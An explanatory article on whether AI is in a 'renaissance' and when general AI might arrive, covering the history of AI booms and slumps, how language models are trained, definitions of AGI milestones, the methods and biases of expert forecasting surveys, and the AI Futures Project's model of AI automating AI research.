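# Is AI progress in a renaissance, and how close is general AI?

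## What "renaissance" and "general AI" mean in this debate

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to get machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as understanding language, planning, proving theorems or writing software. Its most ambitious goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, a system that can do roughly the whole range of cognitive work people do. Researchers have worked towards it since the 1950s, and twice they attracted a lot of funding and then lost much of it. In late 2026 some industry leaders speak of a renaissance, and some forecasters expect general AI within a few years. Whether they are right depends on the evidence and on what they mean, because "renaissance" and "general AI" each cover several claims.

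### Two booms and two slumps

The field got its name in 1955 from plans for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Most of its founders came to believe that a machine could reproduce human reasoning by manipulating symbols according to rules of logic. Many researchers expected human-level machines within about twenty years. Through the 1960s, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), paid for much of the work, mainly at MIT and Stanford, and asked for no specific results.

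Funding then became scarcer. In 1966 a harsh report on machine translation by a US panel known as ALPAC largely ended American funding for it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave Britain's Science Research Council a critical report on AI, and the US Congress barred ARPA from funding work with no direct military use. Most popular histories call the years from about 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter", a period of disillusionment and scarce funding. Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2021) follow that convention in *A brief history of AI*, writing that the field has "essentially fallen apart twice".

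The historian Thomas Haigh thinks the field of AI has collapsed only once, and not in the 1970s. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), he reports that SIGART, then the main American association for people interested in AI, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978, the years that are supposed to have been the worst. He also doubts that Lighthill's report, which the research council commissioned to justify cutting off one laboratory in Edinburgh, reduced funding anywhere else. Membership measures interest rather than budgets, and Haigh allows that the few laboratories that had depended on ARPA funding may have suffered real hardship, but the growth in membership shows that the field as a whole did not collapse.

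Nobody disputes that AI slumped in the late 1980s, after a boom in expert systems. These programs apply hundreds of if-then rules that engineers compiled by interviewing human specialists. The showpiece was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into working configurations. XCON started with 480 rules, and DEC said that it and a sister program saved the company over $40 million a year. Government funding followed, largely out of fear of Japan, whose Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that could handle ordinary language. DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress direct military uses, with self-driving vehicles as a test case.

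Haigh continues this history in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale warned that inflated expectations "will eventually result in disaster". He sketched a worst case five years away, which some colleagues already called the "AI Winter", after nuclear winter. The downturn came roughly when his scenario had placed it. DARPA gave up on its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies found that they had to hire new experts to maintain the software meant to replace experts. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its software, which was more than most other firms could afford. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) reports that attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

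### The deep-learning revival

Researchers developed the methods behind today's systems during the slump, mostly outside the laboratories that had dominated AI. A speech-recognition group at IBM stopped trying to write down the rules of English and used large amounts of text to estimate which words were likely to follow others. Text was scarce, and the group's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. Other researchers returned to neural networks, which the textbooks of the time had dropped. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by numbers called weights. It learns through a training procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation, a way to calculate how much each weight in a multilayer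 network contributed to an error. "Deep learning" refers to the use of networks with many layers.

Both ideas needed more data and computing power than anyone then had. Bell Labs had neural networks reading the figures on bank cheques by 1996, but they stayed marginal for another fifteen years. That changed in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. It was the only neural network entered that year, but nearly all entrants used one in later years. AlexNet combined a deep network, a huge set of labelled images and graphics chips fast enough to train the network on those images.

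Success in vision, speech and games followed, but so did doubts. In October 2022, *Ten Years after ImageNet* asked whether another AI winter was coming, citing AI's failure to predict the course of the COVID-19 pandemic and its limited results in healthcare. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, as IBM's speech group had done, but on a far larger scale.

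Developers have since turned language models into agents, systems that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) recounts that software agents were also popular in the early 1990s, before they ran into technical and commercial barriers. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) describes today's agents doing valuable work in software and science. He invests in AI companies, though he also grades his own past predictions in public.

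### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls this a renaissance may mean that interest and money have returned after a slump, that progress is faster than it used to be, or that the field has gone back to its original aim of building general systems after decades of narrow ones that each did a single job. Any of these can be true without the others. In the 1980s, for example, a lot of money returned to the field, but the systems it paid for were very narrow.

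The claim about money and interest was common in the mid-2010s. In June 2016 Yoshua Bengio, who had worked on neural networks through the lean years, described in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* how deep learning had revived AI after decades of disappointment. In May 2017 Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, went further. "It is a renaissance, it is a golden age," he told a gala in Washington, according to GeekWire. He said machine learning was solving problems in language and vision that had been science fiction for decades. This is a claim about results, and it comes close to saying that progress had sped up, though Bezos offered no measure of speed.

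Ben Goertzel had applied the word to general AI ten years earlier. Goertzel (2007) predicted "a renaissance of AGI, or human level intelligence research" within 5 to 15 years, when he estimated that perhaps 50 of the 2,000 people at an AI conference cared about the subject. That window ran from 2012, the year of AlexNet, to 2022, the year of ChatGPT. He was right that general AI would return to the mainstream. However, he expected a breakthrough in AGI research itself to cause the return, and it was instead set off by a method for labelling photographs and then one for predicting text. Goertzel also did much to spread the term AGI, which Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had suggested to him, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*.

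On 1 December 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called the pace of AI progress "astonishing" and spoke of a "new renaissance" at an Amazon Web Services conference in Las Vegas, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). He expected the acceleration to continue through 2027. Yang Liang's report for the Chinese site DoNews (2026) gives a longer version of his remarks, in which "astonishing" describes AI and "renaissance" describes people. Altman thinks AI will be capable of entirely different things by the end of 2027, and he says people are linking up across fields and finding new ways to create things with its help. His "renaissance" is therefore a fourth claim, about human creativity, and rising test scores would not establish it. OpenAI announced a larger partnership with Amazon at the same event, so Altman had a commercial interest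 in promoting AI.

Of these claims, the return of money and interest is well documented, and the speed of progress has to be measured. Generality is harder to assess because people disagree about what would count. As late as 2021, a Stanford study panel wrote in AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* that every state-of-the-art application was narrow AI. Its best-known example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016 but could only play Go. A current language model translates, writes programs, answers legal questions and works on mathematics with one set of weights, and some people argue that this already amounts to general intelligence.

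### How a current model is made

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they gather an enormous amount of text and computer code, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. Given "I really enjoyed reading your", an example from AI100, the network should put more probability on "book" than on "bicycle". If p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of −log p, which penalises the network heavily when it was confident and wrong. The correct answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the data, and this allowed training sets to become so large. Nearly all such networks use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It lets the network draw on any earlier part of the text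 and learn which parts matter for each prediction.

A pretrained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at solving problems, so developers improve it with reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and training makes the steps that led to them more probable. Sometimes the score reflects human opinions of an answer. For other tasks, a computer can score the attempts by running a program against tests, checking a formal proof or comparing a final number with the correct one. Automatic scoring is practical to repeat millions of times, which is one reason models have improved so much at mathematics and programming.

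Since about 2024, developers have also had models use more computation when answering. Before it replies, the model writes out its working at length, and can try an approach, find an error and start again. It may also make several attempts in parallel, and a further step then picks the best. The same model, with the same weights, can therefore look mediocre when it uses little computation per answer and excellent when it uses a lot.

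To make an agent, developers surround a language model with ordinary software. The model can only output text, but the software treats some of that text as commands, such as to search for something, run a program or change a file. It executes them and feeds the results back as text for the model to continue from. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times without a person stepping in. An AI system can therefore improve through any combination of a bigger network, more data, longer reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and better tools. Most of these consume computing power, which people in the field call compute.

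### Milestones on the way to general AI

In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the science writer George Musser notes that AGI was once a term for technical papers and that its meaning "has slipped". Serious forecasters therefore define a specific milestone to forecast, but their definitions differ a good deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do *most* economically valuable work at human level or above. The standard survey of AI researchers asks instead about machines that can do *every* task. Six milestones recur in the debate.

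| Milestone | What has to be true | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Choosing what research to do; all work other than coding; use outside the company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Roughly, a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Every field except AI research; physical work |
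| AGI as the LEAP panel defines it | A system on sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | Physical work; the hardest tenth of tasks; whether employers adopt it |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Physical work; cost; adoption |
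| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Adoption |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | Machines could fully automate every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Adoption |

AC, SAR and TED-AI come from forecasters who model how AI might take over AI research, so two of the three concern only what happens inside AI companies. LEAP is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the full definition, which fixes the human standard at 2025 performance, so professionals who get better by using AI do not raise that standard.

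The order in the table is only approximate. TED-AI requires more skill than the LEAP definition, since top experts are better than the 90th percentile, but it sets no limit on price. A system that cost fifty times a professional's salary could count as TED-AI but fail LEAP's test. SAR and LEAP's AGI are hard to rank because SAR requires outperforming everyone in a single field, while LEAP's AGI requires very good work in hundreds of fields. A system might reach either first.

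An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task (HLMI) should also be able to do every job (FAOL), and the two milestones should arrive at nearly the same time. Yet in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecasts for the two were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain some of the gap, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both. A likelier explanation is that people answer differently when they picture tasks than when they picture whole jobs. Definitions do not explain every dispute, though. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions even after agreeing on terms.

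### Dates as probabilities

A careful forecast of any of these milestones is a probability distribution, which assigns some probability to each coming year and some to "never". The median is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The mode, or most likely year, can fall well before the median.

Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, provided it has not arrived already. The chance that it arrives in the second year is 9%, because there is a 10% chance that it arrived in the first, and the chance for the third year is 8.1%. The first year is the most likely, but the chance that the milestone has arrived does not pass 50% until the seventh year, when it reaches 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. AI forecasts tend to have a similar long tail of later dates, since a milestone cannot arrive before today and might be delayed by decades.

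In April and May 2026, the median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. These forecasts assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100. The chance averages about 2.3 percentage points a year from 2039 to 2050 and about 1.7 a year from 2050 to 2065. Because the yearly chance is highest before 2050, an expert with these views could reasonably name a year in the 2040s as the most likely while giving 2050 as the median.

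The assumption also matters because the median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at only 80%. Accounting for this gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. This is rough arithmetic, since the two medians may come from different people. Forecasts of AC, SAR and TED-AI can instead assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Dates from those forecasts and from the LEAP panel can differ by decades even if the forecasters agree about AI.

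## What surveys of researchers and forecasters show

Large surveys of AI researchers and experienced forecasters tend to put the midpoint for general AI around the middle of this century. These surveys are the best record of what many informed people expect, but a small change in the wording of a question can move the answer by decades, and respondents disagree with each other far more than a single date suggests.

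### Expert surveys since the 2010s

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early poll of experts on when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. A short version appeared in 2014, so these experts answered before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and before transformers existed. Several later surveys produced similar dates, although their respondents and definitions differed.

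The main series since then is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. In 2016, 352 researchers answered, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone that covers every task, by 2061. They expected full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation, much later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%.

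The HLMI date barely moved over the next six years. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported a date of 2059 from a survey with 738 respondents, which AI Impacts later revised to 2060. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, mostly because time had passed, so researchers had apparently seen about as much progress as they expected.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They answered in October 2023, after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" and ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance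 by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. It gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, which was 48 years earlier than in 2022.

The 2022 survey drew on only two venues, so a change in who answered might have caused the shift. Grace and colleagues checked and found that the extra venues had no notable effect on opinion. Researchers more likely changed their minds after a year of surprising progress.

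In September 2026, AI Impacts published the answers from the December 2024 round, by then nearly two years old, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The title continues "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the expected dates moved earlier again. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues were still using 2047 as the latest figure from a large expert survey, so much of the current debate relies on opinions from 2023.

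### How the answers become one curve

Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half received three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave the probability that the milestone would arrive within each. Neither group saw or drew a curve. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) went back to these raw answers for the 2023 round. The medians were as follows:

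| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within a given period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

To combine the two kinds of answer, AI Impacts turns each person's three points into a complete curve. The curve F(t) gives the probability that the milestone has arrived within t years. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and rise towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers set the shape, and a computer chooses them to make the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three probabilities as small as possible. AI Impacts then averages everyone's curves year by year:

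F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date, 2047, is the year in which the researchers' probabilities average 50%. That can be true even if few of them named a year close to 2047.

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points, and Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. For example, one respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three points exactly, though, the combined result hardly changed.

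The choice of average matters more. Averaging the years is simpler, but a few people entered enormous numbers, which put the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL at about 784,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because no answer can exceed 100%, but the mean and median can still differ widely. Suppose that two of five researchers think a milestone is 95% likely by some year and the other three think it is 5% likely. The mean is 41% and the median is 5%. If one of those three gives 95% for a later year and the other answers stay the same, the mean rises to 59% and the median to 95%.

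Something similar happens with FAOL. Adamczewski plotted the researchers' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The mean curve therefore rises very slowly, and in his reconstruction of the AI Impacts method it does not reach 80% until 2843. Hardly anyone would defend that year as a forecast. It mostly reflects a minority who think full automation is extremely remote.

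Taking a mean also obscures differences between very low probabilities. The mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the mean of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, so a tenfold drop in one person's estimate barely changes the result. The geometric mean of the odds would reflect the drop, giving about 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. But a single answer of 0% makes that result zero, and many respondents answered 0%. Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

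### Why similar questions give such different dates

In the table, researchers asked when HLMI would be 50% likely typically said in 20 years, but those asked how likely it was within 20 years typically said 30%. The two groups were random halves of the same population, so the difference comes from the form of the question. In the combined curves, asking for years puts the 50% point 17 years away, while asking for probabilities puts it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get the 2047 date.

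The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, and it has appeared in every round that Grace and colleagues have analysed. They offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues undisturbed, so perhaps those answering about FAOL were allowing for wars and other disasters. This could explain a small part of the gap at most. The median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If the milestones are otherwise the same, disruption alone could only account for that difference if researchers thought it more than 90% likely to derail AI within two decades. (This is a rough calculation, since different people answered the two questions.)

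Respondents may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work, though their other answers are evidence against this. Before the FAOL question, they had to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. The largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, so many of these computer scientists apparently expected work like their own to be among the last automated. Science came next with 77, followed by healthcare, management and the arts. If respondents had been thinking mainly about the difficulty of building robots, they would probably have named electricians and plumbers more often.

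Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Some respondents may have imagined employers actually replacing workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues saw signs of such misreadings when they tested the questions. The order of the questions may also matter. People who answered about FAOL had already considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time. Thinking through a specific job brings to mind the parts that are difficult to automate more readily than the phrase "every task" does.

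Forecasts for individual tasks fit the HLMI date much better than the FAOL date. The survey covered 39 tasks, and the researchers expected all but a few to become feasible within ten years. Among the slowest were wiring a new house (17 years), writing a high-quality machine-learning paper (19), and proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (22), with solving a famous open problem in mathematics last (27). These tasks are concrete too, but none of their forecast dates is near 2116. Concreteness therefore cannot fully explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, and something about whole occupations seems to make people pessimistic.

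Adamczewski treats the task question (HLMI) and the occupation question (FAOL) as two versions of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His practical reason for pooling is that people tend to quote only the earlier date. Of 20 academic works he looked at that cite the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates and 13 gave neither.

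Pooling stops people from picking the date they like, but if one of the questions misled respondents, it mixes their mistake into the result. Nobody in the survey considered the combined question, either. The spread of answers is more useful. For automation by 2048, the middle half of Adamczewski's pooled answers runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. Some of that spread comes from wording and some from real disagreement, which the researchers may underestimate, since only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about HLMI.

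### Who answers, and who does not

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts emailed nearly everyone who had published at the six venues in 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 18,459 of the addresses worked, and 15% of those people answered at least one question, for which they each received $50. When Grace (2024) summarised the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that such a low response rate made the findings doubtful. Researchers who are not worried about AI might never have opened the survey, and they would probably have answered differently.

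Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that a 15% response rate is normal or even high for this kind of survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about human extinction. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of an AI catastrophe, 5%, as everyone else.

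This is a good defence of the survey's figures on risk but a less complete one of its dates, because people who expect AI soon might be keener to answer questions about it whether or not they are worried. The available evidence on dates suggests the opposite. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. A fuller response from them would have made the survey's date slightly earlier. Highly cited researchers were also less likely to take part. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to views on extreme risks, but this is little evidence about views on timing.

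The 85% who did not respond may hold different views. Grace and her colleagues have looked for this bias and found small effects, but they have also found that the wording of a question has a very large effect on the answers.

Some critics doubt that anyone has a sound basis for such predictions. Grace largely accepts this and calls the answers rough estimates that may well be unreliable. She argues that they are still worth collecting because governments and companies have to act on some view of the future anyway, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than one decision-maker's unstated assumption. Grace and her colleagues also acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may have no particular skill at forecasting. The $50 payment did not depend on accuracy, and most of the answers can't be checked for decades.

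### The LEAP forecast

The LEAP panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also includes superforecasters, who earned that name through unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the panel repeatedly, so it can see whether the same people change their minds.

Experts and superforecasters have modestly raised their estimates of AI's likely impact by 2040. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated that impact on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

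The AGI forecast comes from the eighth wave of the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century pushes the experts' even-odds date into the late 2050s. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which is halfway between the 50% they gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065. As an illustration only, a straight line between those two points puts the date at about 2057.

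Nobody has an instrument that detects AGI, so the institute lets a future majority of the panel decide whether it has arrived. Panelists therefore have to predict both the technology and their colleagues' opinions of it. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues would take five years to accept it would answer 2045. Someone might also give an earlier date if they expect an impressive system to persuade most of the panel before it meets the definition.

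This caused confusion over an earlier LEAP question, which described several scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance. A post on the EA Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality.

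Two experts with very different beliefs could both answer 23%. One might think the scenario has a 23% chance of coming true and that everyone will recognise it if it does. Another might be certain that it will not come true but expect 23% of the panel to choose it anyway. The rapid scenario also only had to be the best match available, so the panel could choose it even if AI had cured no diseases. The post cited an earlier survey by the same institute, on existential risk, in which a change of wording altered the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000.

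The institute accepted the point and, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*, reworded the result as the average expert's estimate that 23% of panelists will choose the scenario. The AGI question in the eighth wave is less open to this objection because it concerns the probability of an event, although that event is a majority opinion about AGI, not AGI itself.

The LEAP experts' date of 2050 is three years later than the AI researchers' 2047, but it should be clearly earlier if both groups held similar views. LEAP's milestone is much easier, because it leaves out physical work and the hardest tenth of tasks in each occupation. Its panelists also answered more than two years later, after a great deal of progress. The need for a majority to agree could explain some of the difference. The mix of people could explain more of it, since LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers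 as well as AI scientists.

The research organisation METR estimates the longest software tasks that AI can complete reliably, measured by how long they take a human expert. In the same wave, the median LEAP expert expects AI to succeed at 80% of these software tasks at the eight-hour length by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2028. So the typical expert expects about twenty years between an AI that can reliably do a day's programming and one that most of the panel would call AGI.

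### Insiders and the public

People inside AI companies expect much faster progress. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *The AI expectations gap*, a comparison of its staff with the American public. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

A system could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still be unable to do an accountant's job, so the 91% does not mean that nearly all of Anthropic's staff expect AGI by 2030.

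Selection probably explains part of the gap. Someone who thinks AI will soon stall has less reason to join a company that builds it, and staff with strong expectations may have been more willing to fill in the survey. Employees also have a financial interest in their company's success, and believing that their work will soon matter enormously makes it easier to work very hard. But they also work with AI all day and can see research before it becomes public, so their confidence may reflect better information. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

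Most of the public has no such stake but also has much less reason to follow the details. Academic researchers fall in between. Early dates make their field look important, while late dates for their own jobs are more comfortable, and their answers about which occupations will be automated last hint that this comfort influences their forecasts. Superforecasters have the most to lose from being wrong because their reputation rests on accuracy, but they earned it mainly on geopolitical questions. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

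## The view that general AI could arrive by about 2028

The surveys put the midpoint for general AI near the middle of the century, but a smaller group of forecasters thinks it could arrive by about 2028. The most detailed version of their case comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group then moved its forecasts later, and during 2026 moved them earlier again. On 10 November 2026, its forecasters announced that they all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development.

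### From coding to the rest of cognitive work

The argument starts with programming. To improve an AI model, researchers think of possible changes, write code to try them, run experiments and judge the results. AI is already good at the coding. Once a company has an Automated Coder (AC), an AI worth more to it than its human software engineers, its researchers can test ideas much faster.

Experiments still use a lot of expensive computing power, so progress then depends on choosing the right ones. The group calls this skill "research taste". An AI with better taste than the best human researchers would learn more from the same computation, and at roughly that point the company would have an SAR. The SAR would help build a successor that does even better research. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect these improvements to carry over to law, engineering, medicine and other cognitive work. They expect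 this to lead to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and then to superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

This feedback loop is the main reason their dates are so much earlier than those in the surveys. LEAP's experts expect about twenty years between reliable programming and AGI. If Kokotajlo and Lifland are right, once AI becomes very good at AI research, it can speed up progress in all the other professions beyond the pace of human research.

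### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a computer simulation that uses this argument to forecast dates. The simulation tracks "effective compute", the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training software. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. At each step, the simulation estimates how much research people and AI can do together. This research makes the software more efficient, which raises effective compute and lets AI do a larger share of the research in the next step.

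In the simulation, AI becomes good at coding first and at research taste second. In August 2026 the authors' median guesses were that AI's taste improves by between 2.3 and 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. A standard deviation here measures how much human researchers differ from one another. If taste follows a bell curve, an AI that started level with the median researcher and gained three standard deviations would be better than all but about one researcher in 740. The AI Futures Project also changed the simulation in August so that a company has to train a new model before it benefits from a software improvement. This change made the takeoff, the period of rapid improvement after AC, less likely to be very fast.

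The hardest number to choose is the effective compute at which AC arrives. The group has tried to estimate it from trends in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up AI gives programmers, and the revenue of AI companies.

The original method used METR's measure of task length, the time horizon. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo estimated that the time horizon was doubling every four months. He also lowered the horizon he thought AC would require, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling rate, the lower requirement alone moves the forecast for AC about six months earlier.

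It is unclear how long a time horizon AC would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon will be easier than the one before. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one parameter that controls this can move the model's AC date from 2028 to 2049. This is a serious weakness because nobody has enough data to say which value is right.

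The revenue method relates the leading developer's annualised revenue to its models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and by August the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The authors extended this trend and guessed how much a company would earn when it reached AC. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the authors expected this to slow, so they used a median growth rate of five to seven times a year.

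Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead give the most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, because it has the clearest connection to AC. All three methods gave similar AC dates in August, which they found surprising and somewhat encouraging (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo says he guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards what they already believed. Lifland had also seen the results of a simple uplift calculation before setting his own uplift inputs. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate groups had reached it.

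### Working through the uplift calculation

The simple calculation needs three inputs. Let u be the speed-up that programmers get from AI today, and U the speed-up at which AC arrives. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the calculation follows u − 1, the extra work that AI makes possible. If that quantity doubles every T months, the time until AC in months is:

t = T × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

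Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 at AC. The extra work then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. Other inputs give quite different dates:

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Speed-up at AC | Months until AC | AC date |
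|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The speed-up at AC matters little. Using the full model's estimate of 32 adds less than four months. The doubling time matters more because it multiplies the whole answer. Surveys of Anthropic's staff imply a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months, after correcting for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months, partly because researchers he respects thought progress felt slower.

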